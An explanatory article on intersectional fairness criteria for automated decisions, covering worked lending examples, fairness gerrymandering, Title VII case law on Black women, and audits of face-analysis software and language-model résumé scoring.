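# Fairness Across Intersecting Groups: The Limits of Single-Attribute Criteria, and Subgroup, Conditional and Counterfactual Alternatives

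## Demographic parity, equal opportunity and other group criteria

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly, and especially whether they disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Lenders, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to help decide whom to approve, hire, admit or release, and a model that predicts well on average can still serve one part of the population badly. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a statistic, such as the share of applicants a lender approves, across groups. These tests are called group criteria. The characteristics that define the groups are called protected attributes. People consider unequal treatment based on these attributes wrong, or the law forbids it.

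Most audits check one attribute at a time, comparing men with women and then Black with white applicants. But equal treatment of women as a whole and of Black people as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of Black women. Most of the tests researchers have since proposed for this problem build on a few older group criteria or react against them.

### A lender and 1,000 applicants

In an invented example, a lender either approves (D = 1) or refuses (D = 0) each loan application, and each applicant either repays (Y = 1) or defaults (Y = 0). A stands for race and B for sex, each with only two values to keep the arithmetic short. The lender's model gives every applicant a score R, an estimate of the probability of repayment. R is always either 0.8 or 0.4, and the lender approves everyone with 0.8 and nobody with 0.4.

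| Applicants | Number | Approved, repay | Approved, default | Refused, repay | Refused, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 208 | 52 | 56 | 84 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Black men | 100 | 56 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Black women | 300 | 72 | 18 | 84 | 126 |
| All white | 600 | 288 | 72 | 96 | 144 |
| All Black | 400 | 128 | 32 | 96 | 144 |

A lender cannot see whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans, so for the last two columns we assume that credit records show whether they kept up payments on their other debts.

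### Four criteria

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | A = Black) = P(D = 1 | A = white)

The left side is the probability of approval for a Black applicant. In the table it is 160 out of 400, or 40%. For white applicants it is 360 out of 600, or 60%, so the lender fails the criterion by 20 percentage points.

The formula for demographic parity does not include the outcome Y, and the standard objections follow from this omission. The lender could close the gap by approving another 80 Black applicants at random, whether or not they would repay. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. Demographic parity can also rule out perfect prediction. In the table, 64% of white and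 56% of Black applicants repay, so a lender who foresaw every outcome and approved exactly those who would repay would still violate the criterion.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion that avoids this. Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = Black) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = white)

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves. The rate is 128 out of 224, about 57%, for Black applicants and 288 out of 384, or 75%, for white applicants. The lender fails this criterion too, but the lender with perfect foresight would pass, because its rate would be 100% in both groups.

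Equalized odds, from the same paper, is stricter. It adds the matching condition for people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = Black) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = white), for y = 1 and y = 0

When y = 0, each side is a false positive rate, the share of defaulters who get a loan. The lender approves 32 of 176 Black defaulters (18%) and 72 of 216 white defaulters (33%), so white applicants benefit from this error more often.

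Both criteria depend on an accurate record of Y, and Hardt and colleagues concede that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased. Loan repayment can be recorded fairly objectively. But if an employer defines a "good hire" by managers' ratings, any prejudice in those ratings also biases the test.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, but the term originally meant equal true positive rates. The two usages agree if 1 stands for the bad prediction, "will default", because a false positive is then a good borrower whom the lender turned away. Here 1 stands for approval, so the two usages differ, and the term keeps its original meaning from this point on.

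Calibration concerns the score rather than the decision. A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% turn out to have the predicted outcome. Calibration by race requires this within each racial group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every race a

Among applicants with a score of 0.8, 288 of 360 white applicants and 128 of 160 Black applicants repay, which is 80% in each group. Among those with a score of 0.4, 96 of 240 repay in each group, or 40%. The lender's score is therefore calibrated by race, even though the decisions fail the other three tests. When groups repay at different rates, calibration and equal error rates conflict in all but special cases.

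The choice of criterion also affects profit. Hardt and colleagues measured this effect using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute in four categories. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months, and they assumed a lender profits from a loan when the chance of repayment is above 82%. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it significantly harder to qualify than others did. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because it limited the lender's accuracy for every group to that of the group whose scores predicted default least accurately. These percentages don't represent a bank's real costs, because at the usual cutoff for prime-rate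 loans about 18% of people defaulted on some account, while only about 2% defaulted on an individual new loan.

### Marginal groups, cells and subgroups

All the calculations so far compare marginal groups, each made up of everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women or all Black applicants. A fairness test that compares only marginal groups is called a marginal criterion. Any of the four criteria can be used this way, and each can also be applied to smaller groups.

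A cell is the set of people who share one full combination of attribute values. Race and sex give four cells, shown in the first four rows of the table. Each person belongs to exactly one cell but to several marginal groups.

A subgroup, the most general of these notions, is any set of people picked out by a rule over protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues write the rule as a function g, with g(x) = 1 for people whose protected attributes x place them in the subgroup. Marginal groups and cells are both subgroups, picked out by rules such as "is a woman" and "is a Black woman" respectively. The rule "is Black or a woman" picks out a subgroup that is neither. It covers three cells and 600 people, of whom the lender approves 260.

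Marginal rates and cell rates have a simple arithmetical relation. The approval rate for women is an average of the rates for white women and Black women, each weighted by that cell's share of all women:

P(D = 1 | B = woman) = P(A = white | B = woman) × P(D = 1 | A = white, B = woman) + P(A = Black | B = woman) × P(D = 1 | A = Black, B = woman)

White women make up 40% of the women and have an approval rate of 50%. Black women make up 60% and have a rate of 30%. The overall approval rate for women is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, which matches the direct count of 190 approvals among 500 women. True positive rates average in the same way, but the weights are each group's share of the women who would repay. Black women are 156 of those 276, or about 57%.

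A group's overall approval rate does not determine the rates of its subgroups. Suppose the lender approves 30 more white women and 30 fewer Black women. The rate for white women rises from 50% to 65%, the rate for Black women falls from 30% to 20%, and the rate for women stays at 38%. If the lender also approves 30 fewer white men and 30 more Black men, the rates by race stay the same too. A rule can therefore be fair by race and by sex and still exclude Black women. Dwork and colleagues had already pointed out in 2011 that demographic parity for a set of people does not imply parity for its subsets.

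### Why comparisons of one attribute became standard

Marginal criteria are popular despite that weakness partly because they require little information from the auditor. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious", meaning that the test depends only on the joint distribution of decision, outcome and protected attribute. If all three have two values, the auditor needs only the eight counts in the bottom two rows of the table. The auditor does not need to know which features the model uses, how it combines them or why one group repays more often than another. Credit scores and many other commercial models are proprietary, so an outsider often cannot audit them any other way. Kearns and colleagues likewise consider it a main attraction of group criteria that one can check them without assumptions about the underlying population.

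A marginal audit also requires little data and computation. Ten yes/no attributes define 20 marginal groups but 1,024 cells. A sample of 1,000 people could put hundreds in each marginal group, while the average cell would hold fewer than one person. The audit compares two rates for each of the ten attributes, which can be done in a spreadsheet.

Violations are also easy to correct, at least for a single attribute. Hardt and colleagues showed that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity without retraining the model, by setting a separate score cutoff for each group. Equalized odds may also require some randomness, so that applicants in a middle band of scores get a loan with a certain probability. In both cases, the lender needs only each new applicant's score and group, plus past data linking scores, groups and outcomes.

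Regulation encouraged the same habit. The "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) is used to detect adverse impact in hiring. It compares the selection rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" with the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below 80% is generally a warning sign. If the 1,000 applicants had applied for jobs instead of loans, the ratio would be 40/60, or 67%, by race and 38/66, or 58%, by sex. Practice is still much the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard audit as picking one metric, computing a single number and comparing it with a fixed threshold.

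Without causal assumptions, however, an auditor cannot always distinguish scores that raise different fairness concerns, even by checking every cell. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations. In the first, race is statistically related to repayment, and the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with race or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, repayment depends on wealth alone, wealth differs by race, and the most accurate score is simply wealth. The first score looks like racial profiling, while the second does not use race at all. Yet the probabilities are chosen so that race, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both populations. An oblivious test, which uses only that distribution, must therefore pass both scores or fail both. Both fail equalized odds, and to satisfy it in the second population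 the lender would have to adjust each applicant's wealth by race, a form of corrective discrimination. Hardt and colleagues therefore present their criteria as a way to find and measure possible problems, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

### Fairness between individuals

Individual fairness is the opposite approach to group criteria. Dwork and colleagues define it as treating similar people similarly. If d(x, y) measures how far apart two applicants are for the purpose of a loan, their chances of approval may differ by at most d(x, y), so a distance of 0.1 allows a gap of ten percentage points. Somebody has to supply d. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they consider justifying its availability among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) requires only a small random sample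 of similarity judgments, but it protects similar subpopulations instead of every similar pair. Ferrara still considers the difficulty of defining similarity the main obstacle to using individual fairness in practice.

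## How a rule can be fair by race and by sex and still exclude Black women

Suppose that race and sex are unrelated in a population and that each splits it in half, so that Black men, Black women, white men and white women are a quarter each. Kearns and colleagues imagine a rule that gives a positive decision to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. If a lender followed it, the approval rates would be:

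| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black with white applicants, finds no difference in selection rates. Yet the rates for subgroups defined by both race and sex differ by as much as 100 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. The term covers any rule that passes a fairness test for each group defined by one attribute but fails it badly for a subgroup defined by several, whether or not anyone intended that result.

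Equal opportunity has the same weakness. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 250 for each combination of race and sex, and 125 in each group would repay. Among those who would repay, the lender approves all the white women and Black men but none of the Black women or white men. The true positive rate is then 50% (125 of 250) for each sex and each race, but zero for Black women. The false positive rates are the same, so the lender also satisfies equalized odds. Averaging can also hide differences in the explanations people receive for decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews a metric meant to prevent gerrymandering in explanations.

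Both results follow because marginal rates are averages of cell rates. The argument against marginal criteria also depends on the moral premise that refusing Black women is unfair to them even if the lender equalizes the marginal rates by approving Black men and white women. American courts have disagreed about a legal version of that premise.

### Counting the hidden gaps

Write p(BM) for the approval rate of Black men, p(WW) for that of white women, and so on. With four equal cells, demographic parity by race requires

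p(BM) + p(BW) = p(WM) + p(WW)

and demographic parity by sex requires

p(BM) + p(WM) = p(BW) + p(WW)

Adding the equations gives p(BM) = p(WW), and subtracting one from the other gives p(BW) = p(WM). Only the overall approval rate limits the gap between Black men and Black women. If a lender approves half of all applicants, the gap can be as large as 100 points. If it approves only 10%, the gap can be at most 20 points, but at 20 points the lender still refuses every Black woman.

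The same problem can arise when the intersecting groups differ in size. The lender described earlier had 400 white men, 200 white women, 100 Black men and 300 Black women among its applicants. If it refuses all the Black women, it can approve at most 25% of its Black applicants, so parity by race and by sex also limits the approval rates for white applicants, men and women to 25%. Approval rates by race and by sex would all be 25% if the lender approved all 100 Black men, 125 white women and 25 white men.

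Marginal criteria miss more kinds of gap as the number of protected attributes grows. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, put the typical number in real applications at 10 to 20. With d independent, evenly split yes/no attributes, there are 2^d cells, each with its own approval rate. Marginal parity imposes d equations on these rates, one per attribute, which leaves 2^d − d quantities free. One of these is the overall approval rate, which is not a gap. The other 2^d − d − 1 are separate kinds of gap that no marginal criterion can detect. There is 1 such kind for two attributes, 4 for three, 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty.

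It helps to write out the case of three attributes, say race, sex and disability. Let a be +1 for Black applicants and −1 for white applicants, b be +1 for women and −1 for men, and c be +1 for people with a disability and −1 for everyone else. Any set of eight cell rates then has the form

p = m + ua + vb + wc + x(ab) + y(ac) + z(bc) + t(abc)

where m is the overall approval rate. Parity on each single attribute forces u, v and w to zero. The four hidden gaps are x, y, z and t. An auditor who also compares every pair of attributes, such as race with sex, forces x, y and z to zero as well. But t can still be large.

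Setting m to ½ and t to −½ gives a lender that approves people who have none or exactly two of the three characteristics "Black", "woman" and "disabled":

| | No disability | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Approved | Refused |
| White women | Refused | Approved |
| Black men | Refused | Approved |
| Black women | Approved | Refused |

A lender can approve half of the applicants in each of the 6 groups defined by race, sex or disability alone, and half in each of the 12 groups defined by two of these attributes, such as Black women. Only a comparison of all three attributes at once reveals that it refuses every disabled Black woman. The same problem can arise with any number of attributes. A lender that approves people with an even number of d characteristics will pass every check on d − 1 attributes or fewer and fail on all d together. Checking pairs therefore solves the problem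 only for pairs, and finer groups soon have too little data to check.

### When marginal gaps do limit the gaps between cells

A marginal audit is sometimes enough. Molina and Loiseau found that the gaps between marginal groups limit how large the gaps between cells can be if the protected attributes are independent of one another, both in the whole population and among people who received the same decision. For race and sex, this means that knowing an applicant's race gives no information about the applicant's sex, whether among all applicants, the approved or the refused.

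Under these conditions Bayes' rule gives the rate for each cell from marginal rates alone:

P(D = 1 | A = a, B = b) = P(D = 1 | A = a) × P(D = 1 | B = b) / P(D = 1)

If the rate for each race and each sex equals the overall rate, the rate for each combination of race and sex must equal it too, so gerrymandering is impossible. Molina and Loiseau measure the gap between two groups as the logarithm of the ratio of their rates, so that gaps can be added. The largest gap between combinations is then at most the sum of the gap by race and the gap by sex. For example, if the rates of each decision differ by a factor of at most 1.2 between the sexes and at most 1.5 between the races, they differ by a factor of at most 1.8 between any two combinations.

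The rule that favors Black men and white women satisfies half of this requirement. Race and sex are independent in the population, because the four groups are the same size. Among approved applicants, however, race determines sex, because all the Black applicants are men and all the white applicants are women. The three-attribute rule fails less obviously. Among the people it approves, any two of the attributes are independent, but race and sex together determine disability, and the theorem requires all the attributes to be jointly independent.

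For a yes/no decision, the conditions allow at most one attribute to show any marginal gap. Suppose women and Black people were both underrepresented among the approved. If race and sex were independent among both the approved and the refused, Black women would be especially rare in the first group and especially common in the second. Pooling the two groups would then make race and sex correlated in the whole population, which violates the condition that they be independent there. The sum of several gaps therefore matters only when the decision has three or more outcomes, such as approval, refusal and referral to a loan officer. Molina and Loiseau call their conditions too strong to expect in practice.

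They therefore also prove a looser bound for attributes that are only roughly independent. It concerns two people drawn at random from those who received a randomly chosen decision, and it limits the gap between the rates at which their cells receive that decision. In all but a chosen share of these comparisons, the gap stays below the sum of the marginal gaps plus a penalty. The penalty grows as the attributes become less independent and as the share of ignored comparisons shrinks.

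That relaxation works badly for detecting exclusion. Suppose the lender approves 99% of Black men and white women but only 1% of Black women and white men. Among the approved, 99% come from the favored groups, so two people drawn at random almost always come from groups with equal approval rates. By symmetry, the same is true among the refused. Only about 2% of comparisons pair someone from a favored group with someone from a disfavored one, so an auditor who ignores the worst 5% of comparisons would record no gap.

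### Black women in the American courts

Courts faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In the 1970s, five Black women sued General Motors under it over layoffs at the company's St. Louis plant. GM laid off the most recently hired workers first, as its union contract required, and it had hired Black women late. According to the Eighth Circuit's decision on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By then Black women held 155 of about 8,500 jobs, or less than 2%, in a metropolitan area where they were nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 the plant cut its workforce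 from 8,561 to 6,378, and the janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the trial judge in the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the Black women who had sued. He held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both." He reasoned that GM had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act, so the seniority system had no past sex discrimination to perpetuate, but the women hired in those years were white. He thought the race claim belonged with a separate suit against GM. He also worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination." The number of combinations does grow exponentially with the number of attributes, which is also why checking each attribute separately can miss so many gaps between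 groups.

On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. It upheld the dismissal of the seniority claims on other grounds, citing two Supreme Court decisions issued in the meantime, and sent part of the case back to the lower court.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the 1976 ruling famous. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she objected to what she called a single-axis framework, which treats race and sex as separate categories of disadvantage. She argued that judges had defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of one of those groups. She used the term "intersectionality" for what this framework leaves out.

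Crenshaw observed in a footnote to her article that a white man who alleges "reverse discrimination" is in the same position as the GM plaintiffs. If he must argue race and sex separately, he cannot prove race discrimination, because the employer treats white women well, or sex discrimination, because it treats Black men well. This is close to the algebra above, where marginal parity forces Black women and white men to share one approval rate when all four cells are the same size. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim because he could not prove race or sex discrimination separately. She concluded that judges saw Black women as a compound class because they measured everyone against white men.

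GM conceded that until May 1970 it had kept all women off the assembly line except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours, so a comparison of hiring rates for men and women would probably have shown a large gap. The judge did not compare rates and considered it enough that GM had hired some women. *DeGraffenreid* therefore shows how splitting a claim can defeat it, but it is only loosely an example of equal treatment by race and by sex.

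*Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) fits this pattern more closely. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, sought promotion at a community agency in Texas where 60 to 70% of the employees and 16 of the 36 supervisors were women. A Black man got the job, and a white woman and a Black man had previously held the two equivalent posts. The trial court found neither race nor sex discrimination, but the Fifth Circuit held that it should also have considered the combination. The judges held that fair treatment of Black men and white women was irrelevant to a claim of discrimination against Black women, because otherwise discrimination directed only at Black women would have no remedy. They pointed out that Title VII lists its categories with the word "or" and that the House of Representatives had rejected an amendment inserting "solely" before "sex." They also noted that courts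 already forbade employers to single out married women or women with young children, and found it absurd to allow the same treatment of Black women.

In 1994, the Ninth Circuit adopted similar reasoning in the case of Maivân Lâm, a Vietnamese legal scholar whom the University of Hawaiʻi had not hired. The trial court had relied on the university's favorable consideration of an Asian man and a white woman. According to the law review note *Lam's Legacy*, the appeals judges criticized the trial court for treating racism and sexism almost mathematically, but lower courts in the circuit have often failed to follow them. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether Title VII allows claims that combine race and sex.

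Recognizing Black women as a separate group can also make a case harder to prove. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), which Crenshaw also discusses, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. They held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs, while white men held more than 70%. But promoting two Black women would have closed the gap between their expected and actual share, and the court declined to infer discrimination from such small numbers.

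### Is the example contrived?

Kearns and colleagues found in experiments on real data that standard machine learning methods produced violations similar to those of a rule that favors Black men and white women. They therefore call the issue "not merely hypothetical," though no lender is likely to adopt such a rule.

The arithmetic partly supports the objection, though. Suppose all marginal rates are equal but Black women fall below the common rate. Black men must then be above it to bring the average for Black applicants up to that rate, and white women must be above it to do the same for women. White men must therefore be below it. So a lender that treats white men best and Black women worst, the pattern many people have in mind, cannot pass both marginal tests exactly.

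In less extreme cases, a marginal audit detects some unfairness but understates it. The lender in the table of 1,000 applicants has a gap of 20 points by race and 28 by sex, but a gap of 40 between Black men and Black women.

In practice, auditors seldom require exactly equal rates. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of white male, white female, Black male and Black female applicants, and approves 60% of each group except Black women, of whom it approves 36%. The approval rate is 48% for women and 60% for men, a ratio of exactly 80%, and the rates for Black and white applicants are also 48% and 60%. Both comparisons just satisfy the four-fifths rule that US regulators use in hiring. Yet Black women are approved at only 60% of the rate for every other group, and this gap passes both tests without any offsetting difference among the other three groups.

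A lender can produce the pattern while correcting a marginal gap. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants approves 130 white men instead of 260 and 110 white women instead of 100, and changes none of its decisions about Black applicants. Its approval rates by race and by sex all become 40%, so a marginal audit would find no gap. Black women still have a rate of 30%, compared with 55% for white women and 70% for Black men.

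### Is every imperfect rule unfair to someone?

Fairness to women does not guarantee fairness to Black women, which is a reason to check smaller groups too. However, only a perfect predictor could pass a check on every possible group. The same lender, before that correction, refuses 192 applicants who would repay. If those 192 are treated as a group, their true positive rate is zero, compared with 68% for all good borrowers. Any rule that makes mistakes is unfair in this sense to the people it misjudges.

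Kearns and colleagues raise this objection themselves and compare it to overfitting, or fitting a model to accidents in its data, because someone has drawn the group around the lender's mistakes after seeing them. Their remedy is to specify in advance a limited class of rules over protected attributes, and to require fairness only for the groups those rules pick out. With race and sex as the attributes, no rule can isolate the 84 Black women whom the lender wrongly refuses, because they have the same protected attributes as the 72 Black women it rightly approves.

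One practical class of groups is conjunctions, which join attribute values with "and." Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate speech policy as an example. ProPublica reported in 2017 that the policy protected "black women" as a separate group from Black people and women, because race and gender were both on its list.

Restricting the rules to protected attributes is not always enough. If birth date counts as a protected attribute, a long enough list of dates could pick out almost any set of people, including the ones the lender misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the class of rules to have a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that the rules can divide in every possible way. Rules of the form "older than x" have a VC dimension of 1. For two people of different ages, such a rule can select both, neither or only the older one, but never only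 the younger one. Rules this limited cannot pick out an arbitrary set of misjudged people, so with enough data a violation in the sample is good evidence of one in the population. The sample needed to estimate an average for each of 2^d groups to within an error of ε grows in proportion to d/ε², not 2^d, although searching through the groups can still take far too much computation.

Limiting the complexity of the class of groups does not determine which groups belong in it. A class that contains only men, women, Black people and white people also has a low VC dimension, and the lender that refuses every Black woman meets the fairness criterion exactly for all four groups.

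## Evidence of intersectional gaps in real systems

Kearns and colleagues ran experiments on four datasets. Other researchers have published results broken down by intersecting group for software that analyzes faces and for language models that score job applicants.

### Additive, understated and cancelling gaps

An auditor who knows only marginal rates can still guess the rate for each cell. The simplest guess assumes that race and sex have separate effects that add up:

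guess for Black women = rate for Black people + rate for women − overall rate

If Black applicants and women each have an approval rate of 45%, and the overall rate is 50%, the guess for Black women is 40%. Here are three invented lenders, each with four cells of equal size:

| Pattern | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
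| Understated | 30% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Cancelling | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0 points | 0 points |

The guess is right for the additive lender. The understated lender has the same marginal rates as the additive one, but its approval rate for Black women is ten percentage points lower than the guess. A marginal audit would detect unfairness at both lenders but could not tell them apart. Only the cancelling lender passes the audit, so only its pattern is fairness gerrymandering in the strict sense.

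Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, separate the patterns using the interaction, which is the rate for Black women, minus the rates for Black men and white women, plus the rate for white men. In the table, the interaction is 0, −40 and −80 points. They tested existing measures of intersectional fairness on simulated loan decisions and found that the measures respond more to additive gaps than to a pure interaction. A large gap between two cells is therefore weak evidence that marginal audits missed something. For example, the additive lender has a 20-point gap between Black women and white men, but its two marginal gaps already add up to 20 points.

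### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known intersectional audit, found that gaps between groups had been understated. In April and May 2017, it tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photos contained few women with dark skin, who were only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark.

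Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used skin type instead of race because skin color varies widely within a race and racial categories differ between countries. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. Of the four groups defined by skin type and gender, darker women were the smallest, at 21% of the collection, and lighter men were the largest, at 30%.

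| Faces labeled with the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
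| Darker women, guessed from the marginal rates | 17.3% | 27.8% | 30.6% |

The paper labels these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but they match the share of each group's faces that the software misclassified. The last row shows the additive guess calculated from the published figures.

A marginal audit would have found gaps in error rates at all three companies, of 8 to 21 points by sex and 12 to 19 by skin type. It would have underestimated the error rate for darker women by 3.5 to 6.7 points. It could also have misled the companies about which other groups had high error rates. At Face++, the gap of 11.8 points by skin type suggests a problem for darker men, and the additive estimate of their error rate is 7.2%. Their actual error rate was only 0.7%, slightly lower than that of lighter men, so the gap by skin type comes entirely from errors on women.

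The term "understated" applies only if gaps are measured by subtraction. IBM's error rate was 40 times as high for darker men as for lighter men, and about 24 times as high for lighter women as for lighter men. Multiplying those ratios predicts an error rate far above 100% for darker women, so their actual rate was lower than this method predicts. The ratios are also unreliable, because the 0.3% error rate for lighter men represents one misclassified face out of about 385.

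Comparisons between companies also depend on the measure. The largest gap between two cells is slightly larger at IBM (34.4 points) than at Face++ (33.8), but the interaction is much larger at Face++ (28.6 points against 15.9). Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, warn that changing how gaps are combined into one score can reverse the ranking of two models, and that most researchers use the worst gap without considering alternatives.

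Differences in image quality could have explained some of the result, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included people of all skin types. Microsoft's program mislabeled 23.8% of the darker women in that set and nobody else. The researchers concluded that image quality did not fully explain the gaps, but they were less sure that skin color itself was the cause, because it may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

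*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but IBM still had a gap of 16.7 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabeled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%.

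Errors in identifying people matter more than errors in labeling a face as male or female. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 vendors. According to ID Tech Wire, African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched when the software compared one face with many.

British police had a similar problem years later with software that compares a suspect's photo with more than 19 million custody pictures in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software at one of its lower settings, and a press report in the AI Incident Database gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Comparing by race alone was enough to reveal a severe problem, and the breakdown by sex showed that the rate was particularly high for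 Black women.

The police did not close the gap as soon as they learned of it. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias earlier. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

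### Language models that score job applicants

Researchers usually audit a language model by showing it applications that are equivalent except for a name that suggests race and sex. The results include all three patterns.

*What's in a Name?* (2024) reports average answers to questions about named candidates for public office. When the prompt gave little information about a candidate for mayor, the averages were 57 for Black men, 58 for white men, 59 for Black women and 60 for white women. The race gap is one point within each sex and the sex gap is two points within each race, so the gaps are additive and the marginal gaps describe all four groups well, although rounding to whole points could hide a small interaction. When the prompt gave more detail, all four averages were 65, and a marginal audit would have correctly found no gap.

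Hiring is a clearer case of gaps that cancel. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew education, experience and skills at random from real résumés, and assigned names so that the four race-gender groups were equal in size. They also estimated the effect on hiring if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

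| | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women, compared with white men | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women, compared with white men | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men, compared with white men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |
| Race-only audit: Black compared with white | −0.07 | −0.55 points |
| Sex-only audit: women compared with men | +0.45 | +2.25 points |

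The last two rows are averages of the cell figures, and for scores they agree with the marginal estimates in the paper. A race-only audit would have found a difference of only 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level even with 361,000 résumés. Yet Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points above white women. An auditor who pooled women and Black men into one "minority" group would have found a slight preference for minorities, of 0.10 points.

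This is gerrymandering by race but not by sex, since a sex-only audit would have detected the preference for women. The effects are also small. With the cutoff at 80, about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women would be hired, a ratio of roughly 91%, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule even if an auditor applied it to race-by-sex cells.

The journal version by An and colleagues (2025) added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and found differences in hiring chances of about one to three percentage points. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary for the economics site VoxDev, reports that all five models favored women and most scored Black men below white men.

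Results for race and gender separately can even mislead readers about which intersectional group is most disadvantaged. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models using more than 550 résumés and 120 names. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reports that the models favored white names in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%.

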